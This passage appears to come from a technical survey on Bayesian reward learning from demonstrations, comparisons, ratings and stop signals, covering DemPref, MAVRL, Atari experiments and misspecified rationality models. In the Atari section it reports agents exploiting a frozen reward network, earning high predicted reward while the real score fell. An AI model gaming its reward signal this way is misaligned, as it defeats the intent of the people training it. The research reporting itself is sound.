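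This approach and the hazard model can give very different probabilities of a stop signal. Suppose the tea robot is about to cross the rug, for an expected reward of 7. Standing still earns at most 0, so with β = 1 the menu formula gives a stop a probability below 0.1%. The hazard model instead uses the rug's shortfall relative to the hall, which is 1, and gives a stop a probability of 39% when κ = 0.5. Which model is better depends on whether people use the button to prevent harm or to complain about inefficiency.

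Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by considering a person who settles for options that are good enough. If the learner knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best reward by ε on average, the Boltzmann formula gives the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the one that adds the least further information. A larger ε gives a smaller β. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1.

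A learner can also make errors when it cannot see the demonstrator's full menu of options. Suppose the hall door was locked when the householder crossed the rug, leaving only one route. The householder would have taken that route under any reward, so the trip is no evidence about the reward, but a learner that assumed the door was open would take it as evidence in favour of the rug. Zeng and colleagues also count the need to know the full menu as a limitation of such models.

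### From all behaviour to a menu of two

In this scheme, a demonstration and a comparison differ only in the size of the menu. Start with a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories:

P(ξ | R) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(βR(ξ′))

Take any two trajectories and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sum is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(ξ₁ | R) / P(ξ₂ | R) = exp(β[R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)])

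If we remove every other trajectory from the menu and assume that the ratio stays the same, the two remaining probabilities must be the ones that the Bradley–Terry model gives, because no other pair has this ratio and adds up to 1.

With β = 1 and three trips worth 9, 8 and 7, the probabilities of choosing them are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the best trip becomes impossible, the probabilities of the other two rise to 73% and 27%, in the same ratio as before. A direct comparison between those two trips gives the same probabilities.

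Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the assumption that the ratio of how often people choose one option to how often they choose another does not depend on what else is available. Pitis shows that this also implies the exponential form. Suppose the ratio depends only on the difference d between the two options' values, as some function f(d), and better options are always more likely. With three options, the ratio of the first to the third is the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third, so f(d₁ + d₂) = f(d₁) × f(d₂). Every increasing function that satisfies this equation is an exponential. The argument fails with only two options because there is no third option to remove, so any increasing curve would satisfy the assumption.

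Ramachandran and Amir's formula differs slightly because it treats a demonstration as a series of choices between actions rather than one choice between whole trajectories. The two formulas agree when there is a single decision and each action is assigned its expected reward, but they can differ when there are several decisions. Suppose one path leads left and another leads right before splitting into two, and all three complete routes are equally good. Q\* is the same for left and right, so the action-by-action formula gives left a probability of one half, while the whole-trajectory formula gives it one third because it is one of three equally good routes. In tasks without chance events, the formulas match if the learner replaces Q\* with a "soft" version, which gives a state extra value for having several good options.

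### When similar options crowd the menu

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested the independence assumption with a small route-choice experiment. One group chose between a left and a right route round an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, both very similar to the original right-hand route. If people treated all four as separate options, the share going left should have fallen to 23%, but 41% went left.

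Their alternative model divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are, so that near-copies share their probability. It predicted that 47.5% would go left. The second group's result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from this one. With only 37 people, the second group was too small to show that the alternative is accurate, but its result is evidence against treating every route as separate.

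This matters for inference as well as prediction. Suppose people like the two sides equally and go left half the time. With β = 1, a learner that counts one option on the left and three on the right would infer that the left route is worth log 3, or about 1.1, more than each of the others. This difference in reward comes only from counting the right-hand side three times.

A set of written answers can contain many more near-copies than a set of routes. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a model guesses someone's favourite pet and is equally likely to say "dog" or "cat". Adding "feline" as an option cuts the probability of "dog" from a half to a third, even though "feline" means the same as "cat". Pitis describes eleven equally good answers from a chatbot, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann formula gives the ten paraphrases 91% of the probability and the one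 distinct answer 9%. The nested logit model, a remedy from economics, represents the choice in two steps, first between groups of similar options and then within a group, but someone has to decide which answers count as similar.

### One demonstration against many comparisons

The information in each signal is easiest to measure if we assume people never make mistakes (β → ∞). Each choice then rules out every reward under which another available option would have been better. A comparison gives one such inequality, R(ξ₁) ≥ R(ξ₂), while a demonstration gives one for every alternative the person could have chosen.

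Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal near a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal shows that the person wants the robot to stay off the rug, but reveals nothing about the goal. A demonstration along the better path rules out rewards that favour getting the rug dirty, and also rewards that make the goal undesirable, because the person could have stopped short of it.

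They also ran simulations in which a learner could choose what to ask for. Demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. Using both led to better behaviour in new environments than demonstrations alone, and took fewer questions than comparisons alone.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied the same question for a teacher who knows the true reward and picks what to show. They measured ambiguity as the volume of the set of rewards still consistent with the evidence. With five signals, all of one kind, in a small grid-world, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. But they proved that with unlimited signals, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than any of the other three.

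Both results hold because a demonstration gives several inequalities at once, but only ones that involve the best option. Suppose there are three possible trips from the same starting point, with A better than B and B better than C. There are six possible orders before any evidence. A demonstration of A shows that A is better than both B and C, which leaves two orders. Comparing A with B leaves three. More demonstrations add nothing, because a demonstrator who never errs always chooses A, but comparing all three pairs leaves only the true order.

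The proof for demonstrations has the same structure. Each inequality from a demonstration compares a best trajectory with another from the same starting point. The full set of comparisons includes all of these inequalities, so it rules out every reward that the demonstrations rule out. It also includes comparisons between two inferior trajectories, which can rule out some rewards that the demonstrations allow. The proofs for corrections and stops are similar. Corrections compare only trajectories with the same starting point, and stops compare a trajectory only with a halted version of itself.

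The ranking of inferior options matters when the best one becomes unavailable. If the householder always goes by the hall, the robot learns that the hall is better than both crossing the rug and leaving the tea in the kitchen. If someone then locks the hall door, the robot has to choose between the other two, and the demonstrations don't show which is better, though a comparison could have.

The word "strictly" in the proof depends on the assumption that at least one comparison adds new information, which may not hold. If three trips differ only in length, a demonstration of the shortest already shows that each move lowers the reward, so a judgement that the middle trip is better than the longest adds nothing.

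The assumption of perfect choices matters more. Under the Boltzmann model with a finite β, a demonstrator sometimes chooses worse options but chooses better ones more often. In the earlier example, the demonstrator would choose the trips worth 9, 8 and 7 about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, so a long record of demonstrations would reveal their full order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Comparisons would then have an advantage only when the trajectories being compared have different starting points. The proved gap therefore applies to teachers who choose perfectly, and it could be smaller for people whose mistakes follow the Boltzmann model.

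Larian and colleagues repeated their measurement with between 1 and 20 randomly chosen signals. Demonstrations left the smallest volume at every budget, although comparisons had nearly caught up by 15 to 20 signals. Comparisons overtook demonstrations only in the unlimited case. These budgets count signals, not effort, and a person may be able to judge several pairs in the time it takes to give one demonstration.

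The ranking can also change with the task. In a second set of grid-worlds, where the main danger was lava, randomly chosen stop signals led to better behaviour than randomly chosen comparisons. Stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas the two trajectories in a random comparison rarely differed in whether they touched it.

Even unlimited comparisons can leave the reward uncertain if they all come from one environment. Larian and colleagues prove this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If every trip in one house passes through exactly two doorways, comparing those trips can't show how much the householder minds doorways. A robot that moves to a house where some routes have more doorways than others would need new evidence from there.

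## Multiplying the likelihoods into one posterior

Once every signal has a likelihood, combining the signals takes only multiplication. Let D₁ to D_M be the signals, whether they are demonstrations, comparisons, ratings or stops. If they are independent given the reward, then

P(R | D₁, …, D_M) ∝ P(R) × P(D₁ | R) × … × P(D_M | R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner computes the right-hand side for each candidate reward, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

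### Three candidate rewards

Suppose the tea robot's designer has three hypotheses about what the householder wants: speed only, speed with care, or care only. The householder demonstrates the task by walking briskly across the rug. Later, the householder watches recordings of two other trips and prefers the slower, steadier one.

| | Speed only | Speed with care | Care only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
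| Likelihood of the demonstration | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of the comparison | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0800 | 0.0420 | 0.0045 |
| Posterior | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

"Speed only" is still the most probable hypothesis, but the odds in its favour have fallen from 4:1 to about 1.7:1. If the designer had started with an equal prior, the posterior would have been 0.21, 0.60 and 0.19, with the 0.60 on "speed with care".

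With an equal prior, the demonstration alone would favour the speed-only hypothesis, and the comparison alone would favour the care-only hypothesis. Together they favour speed with care, because that hypothesis makes both signals fairly probable, while each of the others makes one signal improbable.

The order of multiplication does not affect the posterior. Starting from the designer's original prior, the demonstration changes the probabilities to 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01, and the comparison then changes them to 0.63, 0.33 and 0.04. Applying the comparison first gives 0.52, 0.34 and 0.15 (after rounding), and the demonstration then gives the same posterior as before. A learner can therefore process signals as they arrive, using each posterior as the prior for the next signal.

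### Independence given the reward

Signals that are independent given the reward can still be closely related, since they all depend on what the person wants. The condition is that if the learner already knew the reward, seeing one signal would not help it predict another. In general, the probability of two signals is

P(D₁, D₂ | R) = P(D₁ | R) × P(D₂ | D₁, R)

Independence allows the learner to drop D₁ from the last factor.

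Five members of the household, who all want the same thing, might each judge a pair of trips and prefer the steadier one. If their answers are independent given the reward, the comparison likelihood enters the product five times, and the posterior becomes 0.01, 0.77 and 0.22. But if a software fault saved one person's answer five times, each of the four copies has a probability of 1 under every reward given the first answer, so the correct posterior is still 0.63, 0.33 and 0.04. Multiplying in the likelihood five times would then almost rule out the most probable hypothesis.

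Partial dependence is harder to notice. Suppose all five people watch the same recordings, and there is a 20% chance that the recordings are too dark for anyone to tell the trips apart, so everyone guesses. If the recordings are clear, the steadier trip wins with probability 0.125, 0.75 or 1 under the three rewards. A single answer then has the same likelihoods as before: 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. But five matching answers now give a posterior of 0.14, 0.64 and 0.22. The speed-only reward is about 14 times as probable as it would be if the answers were independent, because the same dark recordings could have made all five people guess.

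The learner can treat the lighting as a second unknown, multiply the likelihoods separately for dark and clear recordings, and then take a weighted average of the two products. If the learner does not know a person's rationality coefficient β, it needs to treat β in a similar way. A careless person tends to be careless throughout, so their answers may be independent given both the reward and β, but not given the reward alone.

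### Choosing the next question

Order does matter when the learner can choose what to ask, because earlier evidence changes which questions are useful. One measure of usefulness is information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward:

I(R; answer) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | R)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward, which can be above zero because the person may find the choice difficult. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give easily.

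Suppose the robot starts with an equal prior over the three rewards and can ask one of two questions. The probability of a "careful" answer under each reward is:

| | Speed only | Speed with care | Care only | Gain before the demonstration | Gain after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.28 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Question B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.42 bits | 0.19 bits |

Question B is mainly useful for separating "care only" from the other two. It is the better question before the demonstration, so a robot that had to ask then would choose it. The demonstration makes "care only" unlikely, which makes question A more useful.

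### DemPref

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) turned this idea into DemPref, a method for training robots. A person first demonstrates the task, which gives the robot a rough belief about the reward. The robot then refines this belief by choosing trajectories and asking the person to compare them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2020) extended the method and analysed the order of the two stages.

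The reward is a weighted sum of a few features. For a robot arm reaching for a goal, these are the gripper's average distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. The learner starts with a uniform prior over the weights and multiplies it by the likelihood of each demonstration, and then by that of each answer. Bıyık and colleagues explicitly assume that demonstrations are independent, meaning that people do not consider their earlier demonstrations when giving a new one. A teacher who deliberately showed something different each time would violate this assumption.

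Both versions use the Boltzmann model for whole trajectories, but their formula for the first belief leaves out the model's denominator, much as Ramachandran and Amir's did. As a result, a demonstration will shift the belief towards a reward for height even if every possible path keeps the gripper high.

Palan and colleagues chose questions by "volume removal", which favours questions where each answer is equally likely under the current belief. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the person the same trajectory twice is an optimal question by this measure. The robot cannot predict which copy the person will pick, but the answer is useless. Information gain gives this question the lowest possible score, because the person cannot predict the answer either. In simulations of four tasks, the robot learned faster when questions were chosen by information gain. In studies with 15 people on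 two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm, participants also found these questions easier to answer.

The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question has a drawback, such as taking up the person's time, the robot stops when even the best available question isn't expected to provide enough information to outweigh that drawback.

### Why demonstrations come first

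Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information about the reward as asking them before. The proof assumes that the demonstrations follow the Boltzmann model, that the robot does not influence them, and that it chooses its questions by information gain.

The proof compares asking questions before the demonstrations with asking them after. The demonstrations provide the same information in either order, since the person would give the same ones. Questions chosen after seeing the demonstrations should be at least as informative as questions chosen without them, because the robot could still choose the same questions.

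This follows directly for a single question, but the argument is less secure for a series of fifteen because the robot chooses questions greedily. It picks each question for the value of the next answer, without planning the rest of the series, so a question that looks best now could lead to a less informative series overall. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that greedy selection by information gain has no general performance guarantee.

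The test of the longer case used 100 simulated users in each of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions. Starting with the demonstration gave consistently but only slightly better estimates of the reward than adding it after the questions. Leaving out the demonstration made the estimates much worse, especially when there were few answers.

Palan and colleagues had already measured how many questions a demonstration could save. They compared the direction of the learned weights with that of the true weights, averaging over the posterior. After one demonstration and ten questions, the estimate was as accurate as it was after this many questions without a demonstration:

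| Simulated task | Questions needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 |
| Moving a robot arm to a goal | 20 |

These figures come from eight runs per condition. Three demonstrations did not always improve on one, and for the robot arm they did worse. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations that concentrated the belief in the wrong place. The independence assumption may also have contributed, because the same optimisation program produced all the demonstrations. If it made the same error each time, multiplying their likelihoods would have counted that error three times.

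A variant called Iterated Correction also uses the demonstration in the questions. The person ranks it alongside two new trajectories, and the best of the three appears again in the next question. The variant helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, ten questions with this method produced an estimate that took well over 25 questions to match without it.

### A test with real people

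The evidence for DemPref includes a study in which 15 people trained a real robot arm. Each person used both Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts because a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well with either system. They then tested the robot with the obstacle in a different position.

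Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for training a robot in future. If there were no real difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time on each question (p = 0.0201). Many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, which may explain why five real demonstrations were less useful than five simulated ones.

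In Stanford AI Lab's account of the study, a robot trained only on demonstrations avoided the obstacle so strongly that it did not try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues found that IRL had put too much weight on avoiding collisions in several cases, which became a problem when the obstacle was closer to the robot than it had been during training. They suggest that more varied training environments would also have helped, so the study does not show that demonstrations are always inferior.

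DemPref was not significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and one participant said that giving demonstrations took less time overall. The study used volume removal, so it does not measure how people would have responded to the easier questions Bıyık and colleagues later developed.

### Atari games without a score

DemPref needs a designer to choose a small set of features. In the earlier paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to learn rewards directly from the images in nine Atari games. The learning agent could not see the score.

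The agent first learned to imitate an expert's recorded games. An annotator then compared pairs of clips from the agent's own play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward network learned to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry model. The agent trained on the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplied more clips to compare. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments the annotator was a program that chose the clip that earned more points.

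The demonstrations shaped the agent's policy directly, with a strength the designers set by hand, and the network produced one reward estimate instead of a posterior. The method therefore did not use the product rule, but the experiments were an early test of whether each kind of evidence could make the other more useful in complex tasks.

The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which are difficult to explore. An agent that never finds anything worthwhile produces clips that give the annotator little to compare. Demonstrations helped by taking the agent to more interesting parts of the game. In Enduro, a racing game, demonstrations made the results worse, probably because the expert played relatively badly.

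Ibarz and colleagues also generated comparisons from the demonstrations by assuming that every clip of the expert's play was better than a clip of the agent's early play. This helped in three games where exploration was difficult, but did harm in Breakout, where the human player had missed an important strategy. The full schedule included 1,000 of these extra comparisons, drawn from a small number of recorded games, so any mistake the player made throughout would be repeated in many of them.

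When people replaced the program as annotators, the results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised the character's death, although dying did not lower the score. People also tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This preference could trap the agent in repetitive behaviour that earned high predicted rewards but never reached anything useful.

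Ibarz and colleagues also froze a trained reward network and used it to train a new agent. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent found behaviour that earned high reward from the network but lowered the real score. When annotators kept giving feedback, they could mark this behaviour as bad, and the problem did not persist.

### A shared posterior for neural networks

*MAVRL* applies the product rule to rewards represented by neural networks, using demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. A network called the reward encoder takes a state and an action and produces a normal distribution, whose mean is the estimated reward and whose variance represents uncertainty. All four kinds of feedback train the same encoder, each through its own likelihood.

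The exact posterior would be too expensive to compute. *MAVRL* instead uses variational inference, which chooses a simpler family of distributions and searches for the member that best approximates the posterior. Training adjusts the encoder to maximise

Σₘ E[log P(Dₘ | R, Q)] − c₁ KL(q ‖ P) + c₂ C(q, Q)

q is the approximate posterior, P is the prior and Dₘ is the feedback of type m. The first term favours rewards that make the feedback probable, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior. With c₁ = 1, the two terms form a lower bound on the log probability of all the feedback.

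The last term, C, spares the learner from solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops require action values, which a second network estimates. C is higher when the encoder's reward for an action is close to that action's value minus the discounted value of the next action.

The encoder's approximation uses a separate normal distribution for each state and action, so it cannot represent the belief that exactly one of two squares is the goal. It can only mark both as uncertain.

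Sampling from the posterior avoids this restriction but takes longer. On grid-worlds, *MAVRL* scored as well as or better than a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, and took under 5 seconds instead of about 155. Repeated planning made the sampler impractical for the larger control tasks.

### Joint inference against averaging

Another option is to train a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and average the results. Averaging can waste information, as the three-reward example shows. With an equal prior, the posterior is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after the demonstration alone, and 0.11, 0.39 and 0.50 after the comparison alone. Averaging these gives 0.31, 0.39 and 0.30, which is less decisive than either one. Multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.21, 0.60 and 0.19. Averaging reward estimates has a further problem, because separately trained models may use different scales, which gives the model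 with the largest numbers the most influence.

*MAVRL* compared the two approaches by training a policy on each learned reward and measuring its performance under the true reward. In these scores, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 that of an approximately optimal policy trained on the true reward:

| Environment | Averaged rewards | *MAVRL* with all four kinds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
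| Grid with a distant goal | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a cliff | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Joint training clearly did better, but using more kinds of feedback did not always help. In LunarLander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, while all the kinds of feedback together scored 93.5. A score above 100 is possible because the policy trained on the true reward was not perfectly optimal. If the likelihoods are correct and the inference is exact, extra evidence cannot lower the value that the learner expects from its best policy. This result therefore suggests a problem with the approximation or the training, though it could partly reflect variation between runs.

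Other combinations were more successful. In the grid with a distant goal, adding stop signals to demonstrations raised the score from 95.0 to 100. In all three grids, the full set also gave the most accurate reward estimate or came very close, as measured by EPIC distance, which is 0 when two reward functions differ only in ways that don't affect the best policy. The distances ranged from 0.383 to 0.520, so a policy could perform almost perfectly even when the learned reward was noticeably wrong.

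*MAVRL* also used the learned rewards to train new policies in changed environments. The changes included more random movement in the grids, different arm lengths for a two-part pendulum, and stronger gravity and wind in LunarLander. In the grids and the pendulum task, rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback held up better than an imitated policy and most rewards learned from a single kind. In LunarLander, they also held up better than an imitated policy, but rewards learned from demonstrations alone did even better.

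### The same number of signals

In those tests, the full set contained more data than any one kind of feedback. The grid experiments used one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals, so adding another kind also meant adding more signals. To separate the effect of more kinds from the effect of more data, *MAVRL* tested every combination with the same total number of signals, 256 in LunarLander and 64 in each of the other environments. It used an automatic search to choose how to divide them among the kinds of feedback.

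In the grids, using one informative kind of feedback for all the signals often worked better than dividing the signals among several kinds. The strongest combinations used two kinds of feedback rather than all of them.

*MAVRL* reports that in the control tasks, combinations consistently matched or beat the best single kind of feedback. However, two of these tasks were too easy to show much difference, since every condition scored above 97. In LunarLander, demonstrations alone again scored 115.7, while the best combination scored 112.4 with a standard error of 2.0, which is close to a match but not evidence that the combination was better. Combining feedback is therefore better supported when each kind adds new data than when the kinds share a fixed number of signals.

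For each combination, the search tried between 125 and 200 settings and kept the one whose policy performed best under the true reward. A designer working with real people would not normally know the true reward, so they would need another way to choose.

### Corrupted feedback

Combining several sources could also protect a learner when one is unreliable. *MAVRL* tested this in the grids by altering one kind of feedback at a time and then all four. It made the simulated feedback much noisier than the model assumed, or changed how readily the supervisor pressed the stop button.

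The full set of evidence kept at least 90% of its original score when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. A single source could lose far more. For example, using demonstrations alone in the grid with a distant goal, corrupting them reduced the score from 95.0 to 9.9.

Demonstrations were also the weak point of the full set. Corrupting them alone reduced its score from 100 to 38.1 in the cliff grid and to 50.0 in the grid with a distant goal. This was about as bad as corrupting everything, which gave scores of 43.2 and 50.0. The score fell less in the trap grid, from 95.3 to 73.0. With only ten runs per condition, standard errors reached 17 points, but the drops in the first two grids were too large for chance alone to explain.

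The noise settings may explain why demonstrations had so much influence. The learner's model set the demonstrators' β to 10, but the corrupted demonstrations came from a simulated person with a β of 0.1. If one action is worse than another by 1 unit of reward, a β of 10 makes it about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen, compared with 1.1 times for a β of 0.1. The learner would therefore treat a common mistake as overwhelming evidence about the reward.

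The comparisons were weaker evidence. Their β was 5 in the simulation, but it applied to the average reward per step. Over the ten steps used in the grids, a total difference of 1 becomes 0.1 per step, which gives odds of only about 1.6 to 1. By this measure, one action in a demonstration can have as much influence as 20 comparisons.

### Weights inside the likelihoods

*MAVRL* has no separate weights for balancing the different kinds of feedback, and presents this as an advantage over methods that need them. But its noise parameters have much the same effect as weights. Suppose one candidate reward makes the first of two trips better by 1, and another makes the second trip better by 1. If the person chooses the first trip, that choice favours the first reward by e^β to 1. One such choice with β = 5 therefore counts exactly as much as five independent ones with β = 1.

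Bıyık and colleagues made a similar choice in DemPref, using a β of 0.02 for demonstrations in most experiments and 1 for answers. They raised the demonstration β to 0.2 in the test of order because the simulated demonstration had no human errors. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) later included the method in *APReL*, a software library that lets the designer decide which parameters of the human model to fix and which to learn.

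The product rule would add the log-likelihoods within each kind of feedback, but *MAVRL*'s objective, as written, averages them, so 64 comparisons have no more total weight than one. The implementation has an optional importance weighting that may correct for this. The constant c₁ affects the prior's weight relative to all the feedback combined, and the researchers tuned it over a range from 0.001 to 2.

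Expressing the balance through β still has an advantage, because researchers can try to measure β, for example by asking people the same question several times and seeing how often their answers agree. *MAVRL* can also treat β as unknown and infer it along with the reward. Its experiments did not test either approach on people. All the feedback was simulated, and outside the corruption tests it came from the same kinds of formulas that the learner assumed.

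## When the assumed model of people is wrong

Real people do not behave exactly as the learner's formulas assume, a mismatch called misspecification. Bayes' rule does not correct for it, because the learner multiplies whatever likelihoods the designer supplies. Wrong likelihoods can give a posterior just as narrow as correct ones would.

### One answer, two values of β

Suppose a learner has two candidate rewards. Under R₁, trip A is better than trip B by 2 points, and under R₂, B is better by 2. The householder says that A is better. In the Bradley–Terry model, this answer multiplies the odds in favour of R₁ by

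P(A ≻ B | R₁) / P(A ≻ B | R₂) = exp(2β)

If the householder's β is really 0.5, the factor is about 2.7, and the householder picks the worse trip 27% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 5 uses a factor of about 22,000. Starting from even odds, it assigns 99.995% probability to whichever reward the answer favours, which is the wrong one 27% of the time.

Asking a few more questions does not solve the problem. Opposite answers cancel, so the learner's odds depend only on how many more answers favor one reward than the other. After three answers, the majority is wrong 18% of the time, and the learner is then still at least 99.995% sure of the wrong reward.

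Overestimating β also lets one source of evidence overwhelm another. If a demonstration has made the true reward 20 times as probable as the alternative, a mistaken comparison should cut the odds to about 7:1 in favor of the true reward, but a learner that assumes β = 5 ends up at 1,100:1 against it. The corrupted demonstrations in *MAVRL* probably caused harm in this way.

The opposite mistake, assuming too low a β, does less harm. If the householder's β is 5 and the learner assumes 0.5, the learner needs ten answers to become as confident as it should be after one. This wastes the householder's time, but the learner rarely becomes sure of the wrong reward.

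### Measuring people's reliability

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether measuring β separately for each kind of feedback helps. Their task was a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward gave each of four colours a score. To calibrate β, they gave the person four known rewards to pursue, collected five pieces of feedback for each, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The learner then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

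When simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. It did much better than a default of β = 1 when people were less reliable than that value implies. When people were more reliable, using the default hardly affected the robot's behaviour, although it made the estimated reward values less accurate.

Part of this asymmetry has a simple proof. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best by Δ, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ), so each mistake counts exponentially more against the true reward as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if the person never errs, the true reward fits the choices best for any assumed β, but their proof omits the Boltzmann denominator. When it is included, a finite β favours rewards that exaggerate the gap between the chosen option and the rest, so the true reward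 may not fit best. The support for guessing β low therefore comes from the first argument and the simulations.

They also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the player's marker keep sliding unless the player pressed a key. The comparisons had no time limit. For each reward, they fitted β on the other four, which gave 35 trials.

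The fitted β led to better results than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not fully independent, and the p-values may overstate the evidence.

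### When comparisons are more informative

In the simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first. Ghosal and colleagues found that this depends on β, which measures how reliable people are. Even with the same β for both types of feedback, demonstrations gave more information than comparisons when people were reliable, but less when they were unreliable.

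A demonstrator with a low β chooses almost at random from a huge set of possible trips, many of which reveal little about the reward. A comparison can narrow the options to two trips that the candidate rewards rank differently, so even a careless answer is relevant. Starting with a demonstration, as DemPref does, may therefore be a poor choice for someone who struggles with the controls. This does not contradict the proof by Bıyık and colleagues, which concerns only when to collect a demonstration that the robot will collect anyway.

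Assuming the wrong β can also lead the learner to request the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop signals. Assuming 1 for all three hurt the learner largely because it requested too few comparisons. In another simulation, the learner assumed 10 for all three, but the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1. This hurt the learner more because it gave the feedback too much weight than because it requested the wrong kind.

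### Treating bias as noise

The coefficient β describes random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several kinds by changing how a person plans, for example making them short-sighted or too optimistic. A learner that treated these people as merely noisy, with β = 10, could do worse than one that ignored the evidence and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead for them to consider. The learner concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

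Knowing the type of bias, even without its exact strength, was often enough to do much better than this. With a fully correct model, biased behaviour could even be more informative than perfect planning. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed more about their reward.

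Because Chan and colleagues kept the noisy model's β at 10, some of the harm may have come from overconfidence. Ghosal and colleagues tried a fitted β on simulated people who were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a policy no better than random. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 when the learner knew the biases exactly.

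Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best β varied from one reward to another, so a value measured on the calibration rewards did not transfer to other rewards. When the optimism was strong, no candidate reward explained the behaviour well at any β.

### How much harm a small error can do

No model of people will be perfect, and even a nearly correct one may not be good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, as measured by KL divergence, but whose demonstrations lead the learner to a badly wrong reward estimate. Such a case is unlikely to arise by chance, because the person departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

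They also prove a more encouraging result. If the log-probability of each action is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward's parameters, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL(person ‖ model)

The average is over the states the person visits, and c measures the curvature. Halving the model's divergence from the person halves the bound. But the condition fails even in a simple navigation example, and Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when the condition fails could hide very bad inferences.

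In the two-point comparison, KL divergence is also higher when the model overestimates β than when it underestimates it. The divergence is about 2.1 when the true β is 0.5 and the model assumes 5, but only 0.31 when the true β is 5 and the model assumes 0.5.

### Six kinds of noisy feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested how noise affects six types of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gives a score to a group of similar situations and actions. The tests used ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving.

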